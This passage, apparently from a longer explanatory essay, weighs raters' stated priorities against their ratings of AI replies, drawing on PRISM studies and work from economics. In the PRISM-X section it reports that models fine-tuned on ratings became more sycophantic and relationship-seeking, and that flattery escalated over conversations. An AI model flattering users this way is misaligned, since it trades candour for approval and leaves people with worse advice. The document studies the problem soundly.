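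Correcting for many tests works only if the researcher counts every test, including those left out of the paper. A dated plan, especially a public one, makes the count easier to check. Chen and colleagues dated their plan but didn't register it publicly. The correction also makes real differences harder to find.

### A checklist for published claims

These questions help to judge a claim that one group's words and ratings diverge more than another's:

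1. Did the same people state their priorities and rate the replies?
2. Did the researchers test the difference in correspondence itself, and how wide is the interval around it?
3. Did both groups rate the same replies to the same prompts? If not, did the analysis let correspondence vary with the type of request?
4. Did the replies vary in ways that mattered to both groups?
5. Do the measures of each attribute track what raters in both groups perceive, and could response styles or crowded sliders explain the result?
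6. Did raters repeat some sliders and some replies, and was one group less consistent?
7. If the researchers removed inconsistent raters, how many came from each group, and does the result hold without the filter?
8. Does the result depend on weights estimated for each person, and did one group rate fewer replies?
9. How many attributes, groupings and measures did the researchers try, and does the difference survive a correction for all of them?

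## Choosing which signal to act on

The Wellington rater ranked factuality first, then gave the higher score to the reply with the wrong date. A developer who has both records can train on her scores, require the assistant to meet her stated priority, or use each record for different decisions. Economists have debated a similar choice for decades, mostly about saving and shopping.

### The case for ratings

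People often react to details they wouldn't think to mention. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent picks an itinerary with a very long layover, which she would have rejected on sight but hadn't ruled out. Her past bookings might have shown that she avoids long layovers. Similarly, PRISM's ratings record reactions to length, headings and refusals, which its sliders didn't cover.

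In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the economist Douglas Bernheim doubts that people have ready-made "true preferences". He thinks they probably weigh up the many sides of their experience only when they have to, for example to make a choice or answer a survey question, so a survey answer has no special claim to be the real preference. He argues that judgements about people's welfare should rest on their choices, with self-reports used as evidence of what they would choose in other settings. In AI research, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names Stuart Russell among those who want AI to follow human preferences, which a system might infer from behaviour.

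These arguments are stronger for choices than for ratings. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over statements because behaviour has real consequences for the person, while talk has few. But a rating also has few consequences for the rater. The advantage of ratings over sliders is that they concern an actual reply rather than an abstract quality.

### The case for stated values

*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the preferences that explain what people do from "normative preferences", which represent their actual interests. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those employees planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. An economist who looked only at their behaviour would conclude they were happy with their savings.

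Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that choices may not match people's interests:

- People accept a default without actively choosing.
- The decision is complex.
- They have little personal experience of it.
- Marketing influences them.
- The costs and benefits come at different times.

At least three of these can apply when people rate AI replies. The facts in a reply are hard to check, some PRISM participants had never used a language model before, and flattery is pleasant immediately, while the harm from bad advice may not appear for months.

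Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan make a similar argument about online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their example, a guest keeps emptying a bowl of snacks, which could mean that the guest wants more or that the guest hopes the host will move the bowl out of reach. They treat the guest's long-run preferences as the real ones. By this reasoning, if someone asks an assistant for honest criticism and then gives top marks to praise, the request should count for more than the rating.

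What people say can also mislead. Beshears and colleagues say only that self-reports deserve "some standing", and accept that people often use them to make an impression. Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that revealed preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to what people expect to get). A slider setting can have the same faults; "Factuality: 95", for example, is underspecified.

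### Unfinished preferences

Perhaps neither what raters say they want nor what their ratings reward reflects a settled preference. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino in which gamblers compared two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. The gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

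Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the size of the prize. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% with non-monetary prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. If people rating AI assistants respond similarly, they may think about ideals when setting an importance slider but notice how full and tidy a reply looks when they see one on the screen.

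Preference reversals don't mean that preferences are arbitrary. Slovic also cites market experiments in which repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eventually eliminated the reversals. PRISM's raters had no such help, and nobody told them when an answer was wrong.

Some researchers conclude that developers should aim for something other than satisfying preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that knowing someone prefers A to B doesn't tell developers why, and argues that written lists of values are also inadequate.

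A convincing answer that gives the wrong date for a treaty fails at part of an assistant's job, however highly raters score it. The job gives less guidance on whether an answer should be 60 words or 120, because no standard applies and the choice depends mostly on the person's taste. The negotiators would also need evidence about what people want, so developers would still have to collect both raters' stated preferences and their ratings.

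### Raters try models trained on their ratings

PRISM-X shows what following the ratings does to an assistant. Kirk and colleagues had each returning participant talk to four unlabelled models in each of four conversations:

- an ordinary Llama model
- a version fine-tuned on ratings pooled from across PRISM
- a version fine-tuned on those ratings that also learned a short numerical code for each participant
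- a model that received a written description of the participant before the conversation

| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with the ordinary model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with personal code | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

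The prices are what participants said they would pay for a subscription, up to $10 a week. The 95% intervals for the rating differences are about ±1.3 points, so all three differences are distinguishable from zero. Pooled ratings account for three-quarters of the best model's lead. The remaining quarter comes from the personal code, and it was too small to detect when participants ranked the models after full conversations.

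Fine-tuning on ratings clearly beat written descriptions of participants, but none of the descriptions tested stated preferences alone. Some held only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment. The others were summaries by GPT-4o that combined demographics and the participant's own instructions with their past conversations and ratings. Outdated instructions probably don't explain why the descriptions did worse, since most participants still endorsed theirs.

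The descriptions also led to shorter replies. Opening replies averaged 262 characters with a description, compared with 306 from the ordinary model and 355 from the fine-tuned ones. Each extra 100 characters raised a reply's odds of being chosen by 57%. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues no longer found that the model with descriptions was reliably less likely than the ordinary one to come first. The version with the personal code kept a significant lead. The researchers used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect descriptions to work better with leading models.

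Fine-tuning also changed traits other than length. A language model graded responses on a ten-point scale, and the fine-tuned models scored higher than the other two on sycophancy (by 0.50), relationship-seeking (0.63) and specificity (0.46). Participants rewarded all three traits. Multiplying each increase by the rating points associated with a one-point rise in that trait gives about 1.1 points for sycophancy, 0.7 for relationship-seeking and 2.2 for specificity. The fine-tuned models led the other two by about 7 points on average. By this rough estimate, sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for a quarter of the lead, and specificity for a third.

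Sycophancy also tended to increase during conversations. A more sycophantic message from either the model or the participant predicted a more sycophantic reply from the other. Someone who rates a single reply can't see how this develops over the conversation.

Still, most flattery may not come from ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares open models at successive stages of training and traces their sycophancy mainly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. That is compatible with PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues made a model that had already been through both stages somewhat more sycophantic.

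People also don't seem to want ever more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o, and extra sycophancy doesn't explain GPT-5.2's appeal.

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how acceptable they found six ways of personalising an AI. Methods in which people give their preferences explicitly averaged 74.2 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences, for example from demographics, chat history or psychological traits, averaged 52.5. The explicit methods included both stating preferences and rating replies, so this result isn't evidence for acting on stated preferences over ratings.

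### Choices against written instructions

A fairer test would give the same AI either a person's words or that person's choices. Ellis and Huang ran such a test, using lotteries rather than AI responses. They had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Participants could look at their choices while writing, and their bonus could depend on what the AI picked. Participants then made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict, once from the old choices and once from the instructions.

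Predictions of a person's new choices were correct 74% of the time when based on their old choices, 71% when based on their instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. The instructions therefore improved accuracy about two-thirds as much as the old choices did. As few as two old choices from the harder questions were as useful as a full set of instructions.

Written instructions could convey people's preferences, but participants left much out of theirs. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's 13 choices, its predictions were right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. Length alone doesn't explain the accuracy, since instructions written by GPT-5.4 brought no improvement over the participants' own.

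Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. This split probably exaggerates how much people differ. Each person faced only 13 test questions, and the two sets of predictions disagreed on about a quarter of them. If choices had the same small advantage for everyone, chance would still produce a similar split, with choices looking better for about 47% of people and instructions for 31%.

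Some of the variation seems to be real. The advantage of choices was smaller among people who were comfortable with AI or described themselves as patient. It was larger among people who disliked gambles with several stages, and among those whose choices broke the rules of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Someone breaks these rules if they prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair of options is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the theory the preference shouldn't change.

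Ellis and Huang gave each participant four opportunities to show such a reversal. Among people who showed none, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices, so choices were about seven points more accurate among people who showed all four. These people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for demographic and survey characteristics.

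People couldn't tell which method suited them. When they had to hand their decisions to one of the two AIs, 56% of those for whom one AI was more accurate picked that one, which is not distinguishable from chance.

The result may not carry over to assistants. Matching a person's next choice is a reasonable goal with lotteries, because a lottery has a few visible properties and flattery plays no part in the choice. But an AI that correctly predicts which reply someone will overrate hasn't necessarily served them well.

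### Predicting ratings for new conversations

Chen and colleagues held back some PRISM conversations and predicted which of two replies to the same prompt a participant had scored higher. A pooled model, trained on other people's ratings with no information about the participant, was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then tried adding different kinds of information about the participant and, separately, using a better pooled model.

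| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add the participant's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Add concrete feedback on other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the participant's own feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add the participant's taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
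| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Stated priorities didn't help in any of the four ways Chen and colleagues tried. "Concrete feedback" (comments on things like length and formatting) yielded one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. That gain could be luck, because the researchers compared twelve sources of information without correcting for the number of tests.

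Participants' past ratings were hardly more useful than their stated preferences. Feature weights estimated from a participant's own ratings improved predictions of how high the scores would be but not of which of two replies would score higher, probably because six conversations are too few to estimate the weights well. The better pooled model combined many small decision trees, so that the effect of length, for example, could depend on the other features. It predicted one more pair in every 90 correctly than the simpler pooled model. With this much data, developers gain more from a better model of what people have in common than from any information about the individual.

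### Serving people by demographic group

Demographic information made predictions worse, although accurate information can't do harm if a model uses it perfectly. Chen and colleagues' model learned patterns from some participants, such as how people of a certain age weigh length, and applied them to others, but some of these patterns were presumably accidents of the sample. In the version of the test planned in advance, demographics changed accuracy by −0.32 points (interval −0.68 to 0.04). This result doesn't settle whether demographics reduce accuracy, but it suggests that any benefit is very small.

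PRISM-X found a similar pattern. Participants' ratings averaged 52 for models given only their demographics and 59 for models given the fuller summary, although different people tried each kind.

Groups can still differ on average. Suppose raters in one country add an average of 6 points to a rating for each standard deviation of length, and raters in another add 5. Suppose also that individuals within each country vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the figure Chen and colleagues estimated for PRISM as a whole. A randomly chosen rater from the first country will then like length more than one from the second only 56% of the time. A developer who set the length of answers by country would be acting on a real difference but would still misjudge many people's preferences.

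Group differences matter more when one model has to serve everybody. In PRISM's simulations, all-white panels picked models that suited other people less well, so developers need to know who supplied the ratings. Kirk and colleagues found no sign that training on a diverse pool made the model worse for individuals. But they didn't train a version on one group's ratings for comparison, and a model can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Demographic data are therefore useful for checking who is missing from the ratings and who gets poor answers, but asking a particular person is a better way to adjust an assistant for them.

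### What a developer can do

Questions about preferences should be concrete. In PRISM, people's requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how they rated length, but their relative priorities did not. A settings page could ask "Do you usually want a short answer or a full one?", show an example of each, and let people choose differently for recipes and for medical questions.

Developers would also benefit from keeping both records and having a rule for when they conflict. Ellis and Huang gave models both a person's choices and their instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. A developer who gives a model both records without a rule leaves the decision to whoever trained the model.

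One sensible rule is to use ratings to decide style, where people can see what they are judging and the aim is to suit their taste. Stated wishes and fixed standards would take priority over ratings on accuracy and candour, because raters often can't check the facts and may enjoy flattery that harms them later. An assistant could also summarise someone's ratings in a sentence, such as "You usually prefer longer answers", and ask whether to keep it. People could then correct a description they might not have been able to write themselves, though nobody has shown that this improves ratings of assistants.

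Better ratings would help too. Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to choices people make with experience or good information. They cite credit card customers, who pay five times as much in fees on new accounts as they do several years later. A developer could ask for a second rating after a fact-check, or after a month of use. If the Wellington rater learned that the treaty dates from 1840 and still preferred the longer reply, the developer would know that she cared more about the background than the year.

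Developers should then test any personalised version against a strong pooled model on new ratings from the same people, and report each group's results with the number of raters and an interval. The best model in PRISM-X beat the ordinary one by 5.78 points, give or take 1.3, among 530 people. With the same result and equally noisy ratings in a group of 50, the margin would be about 4.3 points either way, so the true advantage could be anywhere from 1.5 to 10 points.
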